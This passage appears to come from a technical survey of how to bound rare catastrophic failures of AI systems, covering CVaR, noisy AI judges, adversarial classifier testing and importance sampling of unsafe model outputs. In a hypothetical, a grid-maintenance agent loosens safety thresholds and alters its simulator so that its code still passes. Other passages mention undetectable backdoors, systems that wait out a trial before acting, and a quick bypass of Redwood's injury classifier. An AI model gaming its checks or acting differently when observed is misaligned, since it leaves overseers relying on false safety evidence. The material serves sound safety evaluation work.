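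### What would restore a bound

Testers can limit W by drawing some of the tests from the deployment distribution. If a fraction λ of the tests come from it, every situation is at least λ times as likely in testing as in deployment, so W cannot exceed 1/λ. For example, if a tenth of the tests come from real traffic, W is at most 10, and testers can use the other nine tenths for attacks and unusual cases. A bound on the average loss over the worst fraction α of test outcomes also bounds the average loss in deployment for every shift with W up to 1/α.

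This works only while the traffic stays the same as when the testers sampled it. To cover attackers too, the testers could sample uniformly from all N possible inputs, which keeps W at or below N whatever anyone sends. That limit is practical for a machine with 1,000 possible commands, all of which the testers could try, but not for text, because there are about 2 × 10²⁸ possible requests of just 20 lowercase letters.

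Another option is to test in deployment, for example by releasing the system to a small random sample of users. W is then 1 as long as the wider release resembles the trial. But failures in such a trial cause real harm, and a single one could be the catastrophe the test was meant to prevent. An attacker, or a system that can recognize a trial, may also wait until the trial is over before acting.

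A guarantee for every input would make W irrelevant, because a system that fails on no input has a failure rate of zero under any distribution. Such a guarantee requires a precise definition of failure and a proof about the system's code or weights, which is very hard for a large neural network. Goldwasser and colleagues also warn that even if a training method produced perfectly robust classifiers, a dishonest builder might be able to supply a backdoored version that no efficient test could distinguish from a robust one, although a slight change to any input would make it fail.

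Some defenses don't depend on finding the backdoor. One is to add random noise to each input, which can disable a backdoor if the defender knows how much an attacker can change an input. But a builder who knows about the noise can design the backdoor around it. Another defense is to make the builder prove that it ran the agreed training algorithm correctly, using random numbers it couldn't choose. Such a proof would rule out tampering with the training, but not a failure that honest training produced.

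## Defining and recording catastrophic harm

A statistical bound covers only events that someone has defined and managed to record. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent that maintains an electricity grid's software. Its developers score it on the number of outages and on whether its code passes periodic simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent therefore loosens the thresholds, and it changes the simulator so that its code still passes. Recorded outages fall while the risk of a catastrophic blackout rises.

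Testers would struggle to bound the rate of such blackouts. A blackout may come months after the change that made it possible, long after the test has ended, so testers have to score the change by predicting its consequences. They may miss the danger because a looser threshold can look like an ordinary improvement.

Severity has no natural maximum either, since a blackout can affect one city for an hour or a continent for a month. The margin in Hoeffding's inequality grows with the largest possible loss, so the testers have to cap the loss somewhere. With a cap of a billion dollars, a trillion-dollar blackout counts the same as a billion-dollar one. If the grid has never had such a blackout, the testers also have no real case to test their definition on. A formal proof of safety needs a definition too, although some proposed cautious agents don't need one.

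### Separating catastrophe from performance

A 2016 framework called learning with catastrophes concerns what a learner could achieve if somebody can recognize a catastrophe. An agent works through a series of episodes, each of which produces a reward between 0 and 1 and a transcript of what the agent observed and did. During training, the developers can show any transcript, even an invented one, to an oracle that decides whether it is catastrophic. The oracle should call it catastrophic only if the agent made a catastrophically bad decision in a situation that people could reasonably expect it to handle. In deployment there is no time to ask the oracle, and the agent fails if it produces a single catastrophic transcript.

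The framework measures the probability of a catastrophic failure separately from the total reward if no catastrophe occurs, so developers can't trade one for the other. Suppose they instead gave each catastrophe a reward of −1 and averaged the rewards across episodes. An agent that earned 0.99 in normal episodes and caused a catastrophe in one episode out of 200 would score slightly higher than a safe agent that always earned 0.98.

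With unlimited use of the oracle, the developers could search every possible environment for one where the agent behaves catastrophically, train the agent on it, and repeat until none remained. This search takes exponential time. Adversarial training instead uses a human or AI opponent to look for such environments, but the opponent may miss some.

The framework also assumes that at least one policy is safe in every environment. This rules out an oracle that looks only at outcomes, because some environment could produce the same terrible outcome whatever the agent did. The oracle has to judge the agent's decisions, which requires foreseeing their consequences. For an agent more capable than its human judges, the framework calls for a team of people and AI systems more competent than the agent, but nobody has shown that developers can assemble one.

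### Harm compared with what

An oracle that judges decisions needs a rule for when a decision caused harm. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) compares what happened with what would have happened under a default action. The harm is how much better off the person would have been under the default, or zero if they would have been no better off. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) instead uses a default level of well-being. An action harms someone if the outcome is below that level and taking the action instead of some alternative caused this outcome rather than a better one.

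The definitions can give different results for a patient who takes the standard medicine and has a very rare allergic reaction, far worse than the original illness. Suppose the patient's well-being would have been 0.6 without treatment and is 0.1 after the reaction. With a default level of 0.6, this is harm under the definition of Beckers and colleagues, because withholding the medicine would have left the patient at 0.6. Under the other definition, the harm is zero if the default action is to follow clinical guidelines, as the doctor did, and 0.5 if the default is no treatment.

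Beckers and colleagues argue that the guideline is the obvious default here, and that a definition that finds no harm using this default must be wrong. Richens and colleagues reply that the default is only a point of comparison, not the morally right action. They would choose "no treatment", because the question is what the medicine did to the patient.

Testers therefore have to choose the default before they count harms. If one patient in 100,000 has the reaction, testers will count about ten harms or none from a million recommendations by a medical assistant, depending on the default.

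Testers also need a causal model, an account of what would have happened otherwise, because a log of outcomes does not contain this. Richens and colleagues imagine a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, while another cures 80% and kills 20%. Both lead to a death rate of 20%, so testers who recorded only deaths would give them the same failure rate. But the first treatment kills nobody, while half of those killed by the second, or 10% of all patients, would have recovered without it.

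This problem also affects training. Richens and colleagues prove that, for any objective calculated only from actions and outcomes, the effects of actions can change so that an agent maximizing the objective may choose a needlessly harmful action, even after retraining. The proof requires only that the user's preferences depend to some degree on outcomes. It does not establish that such a change is likely.

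### When a capable agent pursues a fixed objective

Marklund and colleagues study what they call consequentialist objectives, which score outcomes rather than actions. In their model, a designer's true preferences give every outcome a score between −1 and 1, but the designer can give the agent only an approximation of those scores. The agent knows how its environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected score under the approximation.

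The model defines catastrophe using two baselines. The higher one is the best expected score for a policy chosen without any knowledge of the environment or the designer's preferences. A robot controlled by an untrained neural network, for example, would probably just fall over, which is useless but harmless. The lower baseline, which Marklund and colleagues expect to be near zero, is the score when a fully informed agent maximizes an objective unrelated to the designer's preferences. Such an agent might rearrange the world into something unrecognizable. Performance is catastrophic if the expected true score is below a threshold set between the baselines, so the definition refers to a low average score rather than a particular irreversible event.

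To keep the agent above the threshold, the objective must contain at least this many bits of information about the true preferences:

D / A

Here A is the attainability of outcomes. For each outcome, it is the probability that a capable agent could bring it about, averaged over possible environments, and A is the highest such value. D grows as safe outcomes become rarer:

D = V log₂(V/v) + (1 − V) log₂((1 − V)/(1 − v))

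V is the safety threshold, and v is the lower baseline plus half the standard deviation of the score there. Dividing by A matters because the agent may be unable to reach a given safe outcome, so the objective must identify enough of them for the agent to reach at least one.

Marklund and colleagues conclude that almost any fixed objective of this kind leads a sufficiently capable agent to catastrophe, because a safe objective requires too much information. For the grid agent, they suggest that describing one outcome could take terabytes of data and that the objective might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

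The formula gives a much smaller figure for other plausible values. If V is 0.5 and v is 0.001, D is about 4 bits. With an attainability of one in a billion, the objective needs at least 4 billion bits, or 500 megabytes, which is far less than the text used to train a large language model. For D to reach a terabyte with the same threshold, v would have to be about 2 to the power of minus 16 trillion. Nobody has measured v or A for a real system.

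The theorem also assumes that the scores of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one blackout is bad tells us nothing about the next. Marklund and colleagues relax this assumption by grouping outcomes that share a score, so A becomes the attainability of a whole group. They argue that this barely helps if similar outcomes are attainable in the same environments. But a broad group such as "the lights stay on" might include an outcome attainable in nearly every environment, which would bring A close to 1 and reduce the requirement to about D.

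Another assumption is that the designer's preferences are unrelated to what the agent can achieve. This is questionable, because people formed their preferences in the world they live in and may like outcomes that are relatively easy to reach from it.

The theorem also assumes that the agent perfectly maximizes an objective the designer fixed in advance. Marklund and colleagues write that their results cover any objective produced by current industrial methods. However, developers usually stop training early and deploy a model whose parameters no longer change. The paper leaves open when such a model is safe and whether updating the objective during use would avoid the problem. The theorem therefore gives no failure rate for any existing system.

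In this model, catastrophe comes from competence, so limiting capability can help. A second theorem, Goldilocks' Law, shows that even with very little information in the objective, an agent can do better on average than an uninformed policy, for some objective and some level of weak optimization. This requires that some of the best uninformed policies turn out better than others. The theorem does not specify how much optimization is safe, and a better average does not bound the probability of a disaster.

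### What an imperfect judge does to a bound

Even with an agreed definition, someone has to apply it to millions of outputs, and developers often use an AI judge to do this. Suppose an assistant fails once in a million outputs, and its judge wrongly flags one good output in 1,000. A million outputs will then produce about 1,000 flags but, on average, only one real failure, so the share of outputs flagged will be about 1,000 times the true failure rate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that this share is an unbiased estimate of the true rate only if the judge is perfect.

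*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives a standard correction that dates from 1978:

true rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (1 − miss rate − false-alarm rate)

Subtracting the false-alarm rate works well for common failures but not for rare ones. To detect a failure rate of one in a million this way, testers must know the false-alarm rate to within about one in a million. If the false-alarm rate is near one in 1,000, they need roughly a billion outputs that humans have correctly labeled as good.

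Reading only the 1,000 flagged outputs takes much less work, and accurate reviewers will remove the false alarms, but any failures the judge misses stay among the 999,000 outputs that nobody reads. If the judge misses a fraction m of failures, the testers have to divide their bound by 1 − m. For example, three million outputs without a confirmed failure would normally bound the rate at one in a million. If the judge misses 90% of failures, the bound rises to ten in a million, and if it misses all of them, there is no bound.

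The testers can't measure the judge's miss rate, m, without known failures. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) both correct for a judge's errors using a small set of human-labeled outputs. If one output in a million is a failure, a set of 10,000 outputs has a 1% chance of containing any failures. To show with 95% confidence that m is below 10%, the testers would need the judge to catch 29 out of 29 known failures, and they would have to read about 29 million ordinary outputs to find that many.

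They could write the failures themselves, but they would then have to assume that the judge misses real failures no more often than invented ones. That assumption is doubtful if the real failures look harmless.

Human labels can also be wrong. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that testers who treat these labels as correct measure only how often the judge agrees with the labeler. Reviewers' mistakes loosen the bound too. If the judge catches half of all failures and reviewers dismiss a fifth of those as harmless, the testers confirm only 40% of failures, so they have to divide the bound by 0.4.

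### Redwood's injury classifier

Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, tried to build a highly reliable classifier, using a stand-in for catastrophe that was common enough to count (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, 2022). A language model read three sentences of a story and wrote the next one, and the classifier had to block any continuation that introduced a physical injury. Any injury it missed counted as a catastrophic failure.

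Contractors searched for injuries that the classifier would miss. The researchers retrained it on what the contractors found and set it to block anything it scored above about 0.2%. This also blocked about a quarter of harmless snippets but hardly reduced the quality of the stories.

People labeled 2,447 of the 100,033 snippets in a random test as injurious. The classifier missed two of these before adversarial training and two after. With 95% confidence, two misses mean that the classifier misses an injury in at most about one in 16,000 snippets, but these counts can't show whether the training helped. The researchers therefore also measured how long contractors needed to find a new failure. Contractors using a tool that suggested word changes took an average of 13 minutes before the training and 26 minutes after it.

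Four months later, in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, lead author Daniel Ziegler (writing as dmz, 2022) called the team's original announcement too positive. A colleague had needed only about 40 minutes to get a sentence past the classifier. In the sentence, a man's eyes exploded and he died, but the classifier gave it a score of 0.10%.

dmz suspected that much of the apparent improvement came from the classifier learning to recognize telltale signs of the contractors' attacks. The contractors had also submitted mostly borderline cases, such as a remark that only hinted at an earlier killing. Their instructions were to push the classifier's score as low as possible while keeping the text injurious, which led them to the edge of the definition instead of the worst failures.

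The team then moved to simpler tasks that a program could check. It also concluded that future experiments should define catastrophe as something only a capable model could cause, because this classifier could fail by misunderstanding a sentence. Ziegler and colleagues had asked for better ways to measure very low failure rates. Jones and colleagues published one later attempt, a forecasting method, in 2025. The classifier had only 304 million parameters, so its miss rate is a poor guide to how a modern judge would perform.

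### Near misses

Testers can partly make up for the lack of catastrophes by counting a more common event that comes before them. For the electricity grid, they could count every attempt by the agent to loosen a safety threshold, including attempts that a reviewer blocks. If every blackout requires such an attempt, then

blackout rate = rate of attempts × probability that an attempt leads to a blackout

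If the agent makes an attempt in one task out of 10,000, and at most one attempt in 1,000 leads to a blackout, the blackout rate is at most one in ten million tasks.

Showing that at most one attempt in 1,000 causes a blackout is difficult. With 95% confidence, it takes 3,000 attempts without a blackout, and the agent needs about 30 million tasks to make that many. Testing directly for a blackout rate of one in ten million takes just as many tasks, so counting attempts reduces testing only if the testers can learn the probability in another way, such as by staging 3,000 attempts in a simulator. They must then assume that real attempts are no more likely to cause a blackout than staged ones.

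The calculation also leaves out any blackout without a recorded attempt. Such blackouts become more likely if developers train the agent to reduce the count, because the agent may learn to loosen thresholds in ways the log does not capture. In a hypothetical from Marklund and colleagues, an agent reduces its count of outages by weakening the safeguard that caused most of them.

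## Bounds on the worst fraction of outcomes

Counting failures or near misses reduces every outcome to a yes or a no, but many harms come in degrees. Testers who score harms by size can measure how bad the worst outcomes are. Investors already measure portfolio risk this way.

### Value-at-risk and CVaR

The value-at-risk at tail fraction α is the smallest loss that at least a fraction 1 − α of outcomes do not exceed. The conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the average loss over the worst fraction α of outcomes. Suppose a company tests an AI agent on 100 server maintenance tasks and records how much downtime each one causes:

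| Downtime | Tasks |
|---|---|
| None | 90 |
| 1 hour | 6 |
| 5 hours | 3 |
| 40 hours | 1 |

The average downtime is 0.61 hours per task. At α = 5%, the value-at-risk is 1 hour, because 96 of the 100 tasks caused an hour of downtime or less and only 90 caused none. The worst five tasks caused 40, 5, 5, 5 and 1 hours, so the CVaR, which is their average, is 11.2 hours.

If the longest outage had lasted 400 hours instead of 40, the value-at-risk would still be 1 hour, but the CVaR would be 83.2 hours. Value-at-risk often understates the danger in the tail in this way, which is why Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) prefer CVaR in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*. CVaR, however, gives every loss in the tail the same weight. *Spectral risk-based learning using unbounded losses* (Holland and Haress, 2021) studies a broader family of measures that can give more weight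 to the most extreme losses.

In 2000 Rockafellar and Uryasev published a formula that gives the CVaR without first finding the value-at-risk:

CVaR = minimum over t of [ t + (average excess over t) / α ]

The excess is the amount by which a loss exceeds t, or zero if it doesn't. In the example, t = 0 gives 12.2 hours, t = 1 gives 11.2 and t = 5 gives 12. The minimum is at the value-at-risk. The formula also handles ties correctly. Averaging all tasks with at least an hour of downtime would give 6.1 hours, because those tasks make up 10% of the total instead of 5%.

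### CVaR as a worst-case reweighting

CVaR has a second formula, which Mhammedi, Guedj and Williamson (2020), in *PAC-Bayesian Bound for the Conditional Value at Risk*, use in their proofs:

CVaR = maximum over weights w of [ average of w × loss ]

The weights must lie between 0 and 1/α and average 1. At α = 5%, no weight can exceed 20. The most harmful choice gives a weight of 20 to each of the five worst tasks and 0 to the others, which again produces 11.2 hours.

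These weights are density ratios, so a 5% CVaR bounds the average loss under any deployment shift whose density ratio is at most 20. The density-ratio inequality would give a limit of 20 × 0.61, or 12.2 hours. The CVaR is slightly lower because ten tasks caused downtime, and they can't all have a weight of 20 if the weights average 1.

Covering the earlier tax deadline example requires an α of 1%, and covering an attacker who knows the 40-bit trigger requires an α of about one in a trillion.

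### Why the worst fraction is harder to estimate

With 10,000 tests and an α of 1%, only about 100 tests fall in the tail. The others help locate the threshold but provide no information about the size of the losses above it. The formula also divides by α, which multiplies any error in the average excess by 100. For losses between 0 and 1, the margin on the CVaR shrinks in proportion to 1/√(αn), compared with 1/√n for an ordinary average, so reaching the same margin can take 100 times as many tests.

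Testers must estimate the threshold from the same data. If two of the one-hour outages had lasted five hours, the value-at-risk would have jumped from 1 hour to 5, but the CVaR would have risen only from 11.2 to 12. The CVaR changes less because it is the minimum of the formula over t, and small errors in t barely change the formula's value near its minimum.

Mulumudi, Aminian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk*, show that this error is smaller than ordinary sampling error when enough losses lie close to the threshold. If almost none do, a tiny change in the distribution can move the threshold a long way, however many tests there are.

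The sample CVaR also tends to be too low. It uses the threshold t that minimizes the formula on the sample, so it can't be higher than the value the true threshold would give on the same data. Testers therefore need an upper bound on the true CVaR as well as an estimate.

### The PAC-Bayesian bound

Mhammedi and colleagues prove such a bound for systems that developers chose using the test data. Before seeing the data, the developers assign a prior, a probability distribution over candidate systems. Afterwards they choose a second distribution, the posterior, which can favor the candidates that did well. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much the posterior differs from the prior. It is zero if there was only one candidate, and ln 1,000, or about 6.9, if the developers picked one of 1,000 candidates with equal prior weight.

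The bound requires n ≥ 2 i.i.d. tests, losses between 0 and 1, and a δ below one half. With probability at least 1 − 2δ,

C ≤ Ĉ + √( 27ĈK / (5αn) ) + 2εĈ + 27K / (5αn)

where

- C is the true CVaR of a system drawn from the posterior, averaged over such draws
- Ĉ is the CVaR in the sample, after averaging the loss on each test over the posterior
- K = KL divergence + ln(N/δ)
- ε = √( ln(N/δ) / (2αn) ) + ln(N/δ) / (3αn)
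- N = log₂(n/α), rounded up to a whole number

The proof multiplies each loss by its weight in the worst-case reweighting. The expected value of this product is the CVaR, so standard results about averages apply. In a finite sample the weights may not average exactly 1, and ε allows for this.

Suppose the sample CVaR is 0.1 on a scale where the worst possible loss is 1. With δ at 0.5%, for a confidence of 99%, the bound gives these limits:

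| Tests | Tail fraction α | KL divergence | Upper limit on CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 0 | 0.81 |
| 1 million | 1% | 0 | 0.13 |
| 1 million | 0.01% | 0 | 0.84 |
| 1 million | 1% | 6.9 | 0.14 |
| 1 million | 1% | 1,000 | 0.88 |

The limits of 0.81 and 0.84 are nearly useless, and in both cases only about 100 tests fall in the tail. Choosing among 1,000 versions loosens the limit very little, but training that moves the posterior far from the prior loosens it much more, as the last row shows.

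This bound is tighter when the sample CVaR, Ĉ, is small, because its slowest-shrinking terms are multiplied by Ĉ or its square root. If Ĉ is zero, only the last term remains, and it shrinks in proportion to 1/(αn).

### Heavy tails and corrupted data

The bound above assumes a known maximum loss. Outages, lawsuits and financial losses often have heavy tails, meaning extremely large losses are rare but not rare enough to ignore. One such loss can dominate the sample CVaR, so the estimate varies widely from one sample to the next.

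Holland and Haress (2020), in *Learning with CVaR-based feedback under potentially heavy tails*, split the data in half to deal with this. They get the threshold from one half. In the other half, they set every loss below the threshold to zero, estimate the average with a method that resists outliers, and divide by α. One outlier-resistant method is the median of means, which splits the data into groups, averages each group and takes the median of those averages.

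The method needs enough tests in the tail to estimate the threshold accurately. If each half has about 100 tail tests, the estimated threshold lies between the true values-at-risk for 2α and α/2, except with a probability of about one in a billion. With only ten in each half, the probability that it lies in that range is guaranteed only to be at least 77%.

The error in the CVaR estimate shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, provided the losses have finite variance and the distribution is neither too flat nor too steep near the threshold. To turn this into a numerical guarantee, testers must bound the variance and the steepness.

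Resistance to outliers is a drawback when the outlier is the event of interest. If the company splits its 100 maintenance tasks into ten equal groups, the 40-hour outage affects the average of only one group, so the median of the ten averages is the same whether that outage lasted 40 hours or 40,000. The guarantee can still hold, but only because the variance assumption limits how common such outages can be.

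Mulumudi and colleagues allow the loss to have infinite variance. They assume a known limit on the average of the loss raised to the power 1 + λ, where λ is at most 1. The error then shrinks in proportion to n^(−λ/(1 + λ)), where n is the number of tests, and they prove that no method can improve on this rate without stronger assumptions. With a limit on the average squared loss (λ = 1), cutting the error tenfold takes 100 times as many tests. It takes 1,000 times as many when λ is 0.5, and 100 billion times as many when λ is 0.1.

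Corrupted records cause an error that more tests can't remove. Suppose the average squared loss is at most 1 and someone has falsified one record in 10,000. If each falsified record hides a loss of 100, the measured average loss is 0.01 too low. Dividing by an α of 1% gives an error of 1 in the CVaR. Mulumudi and colleagues propose an estimator that caps extreme losses and takes medians across groups, and its error from corruption is of this unavoidable size. They note that it is impractical to compute when developers are choosing among systems with many parameters.

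Heavy tails can also make the choice between two systems unstable. Mulumudi and colleagues construct a case where one system truly has the lower CVaR, but adding or removing a single test result can reverse the ranking in the sample. The probability of drawing such a sample falls only slowly as the number of tests grows.

### Catastrophes that either happen or do not

For a catastrophe with a loss of 1 and a probability p below α, the worst fraction α of outcomes contains every catastrophe and some harmless outcomes. The average over that fraction is

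CVaR = p / α

The CVaR is therefore just the failure rate p divided by α. If p is one in a billion and α is 1%, the CVaR is one in ten million, and multiplying it by α gives p again.

CVaR can even be the same for a nuisance and a disaster. One of the assistants described earlier costs its user a dollar once in 1,000 uses, and the other causes a million-dollar loss once in a billion uses. Both have a CVaR of 10 cents at an α of 1% and one dollar at an α of 0.1%. They differ only at smaller values of α. At one in a million, the CVaR is still a dollar for the first assistant but $1,000 for the second, and estimating CVaR at that level takes many millions of tests.

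A sample without failures has a CVaR of zero at every α. After a million tests of one fixed system without a failure, the bound of Mhammedi and colleagues limits the 1% CVaR to about 0.0046 with 99% confidence, which corresponds to a failure rate of 46 in a million. The simple bound for tests without failures gives 4.6 in a million from the same data. The first bound is ten times weaker here because it has to hold for every kind of loss between 0 and 1.

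Some methods produce a falsely reassuring result in this situation. *READY or Not* (2026), which proposes a procedure for approving AI agents for business use, computes an upper limit on CVaR by bootstrapping. The testers repeatedly draw samples from their test results, with replacement, and take a high percentile of the resulting CVaRs. If the original results contain no losses, every sample has a CVaR of zero, so the upper limit is also zero.

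*READY or Not* requires a verdict of "insufficient evidence" when the tail contains too few observations for a precise limit, and it forbids testers from relaxing the threshold to let the agent pass. Testers must also set the loss function, α, the acceptable risk and the confidence level before they look at the results.

### Losses without a known maximum

Suppose an assistant has a one-in-a-billion chance per use of causing a trillion-dollar loss, and otherwise causes none. Its average loss is $1,000 per use, but there is a 99.9% chance that a million tests will show no loss, the same result a harmless assistant would give. If the rare loss were a thousand times larger, the average would rise to $1 million per use, but the tests would be no more likely to reveal it.

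Suppose a statistical rule gives a finite upper limit on the average loss after a million clean tests. Whatever the limit, there is a possible assistant whose rare loss is large enough to push its average above that limit, and for that assistant the rule would be wrong 99.9% of the time. So no rule that holds with 95% confidence for every possible assistant can give a finite limit after a clean run. CVaR is never lower than the average, so testers can't bound it either.

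Bahadur and Savage (1956) proved in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems* that a method valid for every distribution with a finite mean can't produce confidence intervals of finite length for that mean, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains. Assuming that the variance is finite doesn't help. According to *Catoni-style confidence sequences for heavy-tailed mean estimation* (2022), testers need to know a numerical upper bound on the variance or a similar measure of spread.

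Such a number limits how much the tail can add to the average loss. If the average squared loss is at most 100, for example, losses above 10,000 can add at most 0.01 to the average loss. But we can't confirm the number with the same tests. The trillion-dollar loss would raise the average squared loss by 10¹⁵ but would almost certainly not appear in a million tests. Extreme value theory replaces the number with an assumption about the shape of the tail, which also needs support from outside the sample.

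A company can sometimes enforce a maximum loss. If an agent can spend money only from an account that holds $10,000, and the bank allows no overdraft, its direct spending losses can't exceed that amount. There is no similar limit on the harm a released pathogen could cause.

### Graded harms in language models

Tail bounds are most useful when moderate losses are common and the worst losses are more severe versions of them. If an agent causes some downtime in 10% of a million tasks, the worst 1% of tasks contains 10,000 outages of various lengths. Testers can then bound the CVaR closely if they have a credible limit on the length of an outage.

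Toxic language has both features, since it varies in severity and classifiers score it from 0 to 1. Developers can apply tail measures to it at several stages. *Prompt Risk Control* (2023) uses them to choose among instructions for a fixed model. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) applies them during training, on the grounds that limiting the average harm of a model's answers gives no guarantee about the worst ones. It compares the whole distribution of harm scores with a reference model's.

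In a 2025 study, Chen and colleagues filtered the answers of a trained model, LLaMA 2 7B. They had it write 40 answers to each of 10,000 prompts and discarded low-quality and repetitive ones. A classifier that takes little compute then scored the rest, and the filter removed any answer that scored above a cutoff. The loss for a prompt was the highest true toxicity among the remaining answers, or zero if none remained, in which case the model would decline to respond.

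Chen and colleagues used 6,000 calibration prompts to find the loosest cutoff that kept an upper confidence limit on the CVaR below a target. They tested it on the other 4,000 prompts, with targets from 0.15 to 0.35 and 95% confidence. The method met its targets for the worst 50%, 25% and 10% of prompts. The worst 10% of the calibration data contained 600 prompts, far more than testers would have for a rare catastrophe.

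The "true" toxicity scores came from an existing classifier instead of people, and the flawed classifier was a version retrained on a biased sample. The experiment therefore shows that the filter can correct for a flawed classifier, but not how well it would match human judgment. The theoretical guarantee is approximate for a finite sample and covers only new prompts from the same distribution.

*Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by the same team, removes the need for a fixed distribution by adjusting the cutoff after every prompt. The cutoff tightens when recent losses are too high and loosens when they are low. The team tested this on Llama 3.2-3B with a target CVaR of 0.1 over the worst 15% of outcomes. In one run the mix of answers stayed the same, in another it became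 steadily more toxic, and in a third it also jumped suddenly. The CVaR settled near 0.1 in all three, though more slowly and with larger swings when the mix changed. A fixed cutoff set on the first 1,000 samples was so strict that it blocked many more answers and kept the CVaR far below the target.

The guarantee holds for any sequence of losses between known limits, even if an adversary chooses each one after seeing the cutoff. After T rounds, the CVaR of all the losses exceeds the target by at most a constant divided by √T. With the constants in the proof and the settings of this experiment, that bound falls to 0.01 after about three million rounds.

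This control works only if the system can refuse to answer, because blocking every answer must bring the loss to zero. It also needs an accurate toxicity score after each round, including for harmful answers that reached a user. The controller tightens the cutoff only after losses occur, so it can correct a run of insulting replies but can't undo a catastrophe in the first round.

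## Experiments that estimate and forecast rare failures

Random tests rarely include the situations in which a good system fails. Testers can learn more from the same number of tests if they have some idea of which situations cause failures.

In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) searched for rare failures in two kinds of simulated agent, one driving a car around a track and the other keeping a humanoid body standing. A typical humanoid agent fell only about once in 110,000 attempts, too rarely to learn a pattern from its falls. The researchers therefore used records from training, when earlier versions of the agent fell much more often, to train a neural network to predict how likely a fall was from each starting position. They then drew many random positions, ran the finished agent from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until it fell.

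The median number of attempts needed to find a failure dropped from 1,000 to 5 for the driving agents and from 110,000 to 33 for the humanoids. The median reduction per agent was 198-fold for driving and 3,100-fold for the humanoids. For the humanoids, the expected search time fell from 77 hours to 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor. A simpler search, which reran the starting positions that had caused falls in training, never found a failure in one humanoid agent. That agent had learned to handle those positions but could still fall from others.

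### Importance sampling

Finding a failure doesn't show how often failures happen. Importance sampling estimates the rate by drawing tests from a distribution in which failures are common, then weighting each result by the test's probability density in real use divided by its density in testing.

Suppose one request in 10,000 asks an assistant to delete files, and the assistant mishandles 1% of these requests. Its failure rate is then one in a million, and random testing would find one failure per million requests on average. The testers instead run 1,000 tests and make half of them deletion requests, which should produce about five failures. Deletion requests are 5,000 times more common in these tests than in use, so each failure has a weight of 1/5,000:

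estimated failure rate = 5 × (1/5,000) / 1,000 = one in a million

This estimator is unbiased for any test distribution that gives every possible failure some chance of appearing. Its average over many repetitions of the experiment then equals the true rate, but a poor choice of distribution makes individual estimates vary enormously.

Suppose the assistant also mishandles one in 100,000 ordinary requests, which raises its true failure rate to about 11 in a million. The 500 ordinary requests in the test have only a 0.5% chance of including one of these failures. The other 99.5% of the time, the testers still report about one in a million, which is 11 times too low. If the test does include one, that failure has a weight of about 2, and the estimate jumps to about 2 in 1,000, which is about 180 times too high. These errors cancel on average, so the estimator is unbiased, but its estimates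 are almost never close to the true rate.

An upper bound has to allow for failures that the testers missed. If the assistant handles 500 ordinary requests without a failure, the clean-run bound shows only that it fails on at most 0.6% of such requests, at 95% confidence. That limit is 6,000 times the estimate. Oversampling deletion requests doesn't tighten the bound, because it provides no information about other requests.

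Uesato and colleagues also used their predictor for importance sampling. To get within a factor of three of the true failure rate 95% of the time, they needed 750 driving runs instead of 11,000, and 15,000 humanoid runs instead of 510,000. These 14-fold and 34-fold reductions are much smaller than those for finding a single failure, because an accurate estimate has to include every common way of failing. The method assumes that the earlier agents failed in similar ways to the finished one. If the predictor rates a dangerous position as safe, testers will rarely try it, and Uesato and colleagues warn that their estimate will then often be too low.

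### Sampling from an unsafe copy of a language model

A language model samples its answers at random, so it may occasionally give a harmful answer to a query it usually refuses. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) asked five small models 313 harmful questions without any jailbreak. When Llama-3.1-8B gave one answer per question, always choosing the most likely next word, it answered 1.6% of the questions harmfully. When it gave 10,000 sampled answers per question, it answered 74% of the questions harmfully at least once. With few samples, Llama looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B because it answered fewer questions harmfully, but the order reversed after about 1,000 samples per question.

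To estimate these probabilities with fewer samples, the researchers made an unsafe version of each model that produces harmful answers much more often. They compared the model's average internal activity on safe and unsafe examples, then added the difference to its activity as it wrote. They weighted each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one, a ratio that testers with access to both models can calculate exactly.

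Estimates from 1,000 samples of the unsafe version generally agreed with those from 10,000 samples of the original. Across the experiments, which also covered flattery and invented facts, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It could estimate a probability of around 10⁻⁴ from 500 samples.

The study could not check estimates much below 10⁻⁴, because 10,000 ordinary samples will usually contain no example of anything that rare. The comparison also left out questions for which those samples contained no harmful answer. One of the smallest estimates, 5 × 10⁻¹², was for a question asking Phi-4 about making someone feel inferior because of their gender. When another model reworded the question to ask about belittling someone, the estimate rose to 1.5 × 10⁻³. Rewording a question about spreading xenophobia raised the estimate for Phi-4 from about 10⁻⁶ to 0.19. A low probability for one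 wording is therefore weak evidence that the risk is low when other users ask the same thing in different words.

In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) reached much lower probabilities by retraining the model. Their training rewards a signal related to the failure, so it doesn't need any examples of the failure. For example, if the failure were an agent deleting important data, the signal could be the probability that the agent issues a delete command. A penalty keeps the retrained model close to the original. Without it, the model might learn one easy way to fail and almost never produce the others, which would then have huge weights when they did appear.

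To check their estimates, Yang and colleagues needed events with known probabilities. Measuring a probability of 10⁻⁹ to within 10% by ordinary sampling would take about 10¹¹ answers, so they mostly used a simpler event, whether a chosen token (a word or part of a word) appears when the model continues "Once upon a time". Because the model assigns a probability to every token at each step, even a story without the chosen token helps to measure how likely that token was to appear.

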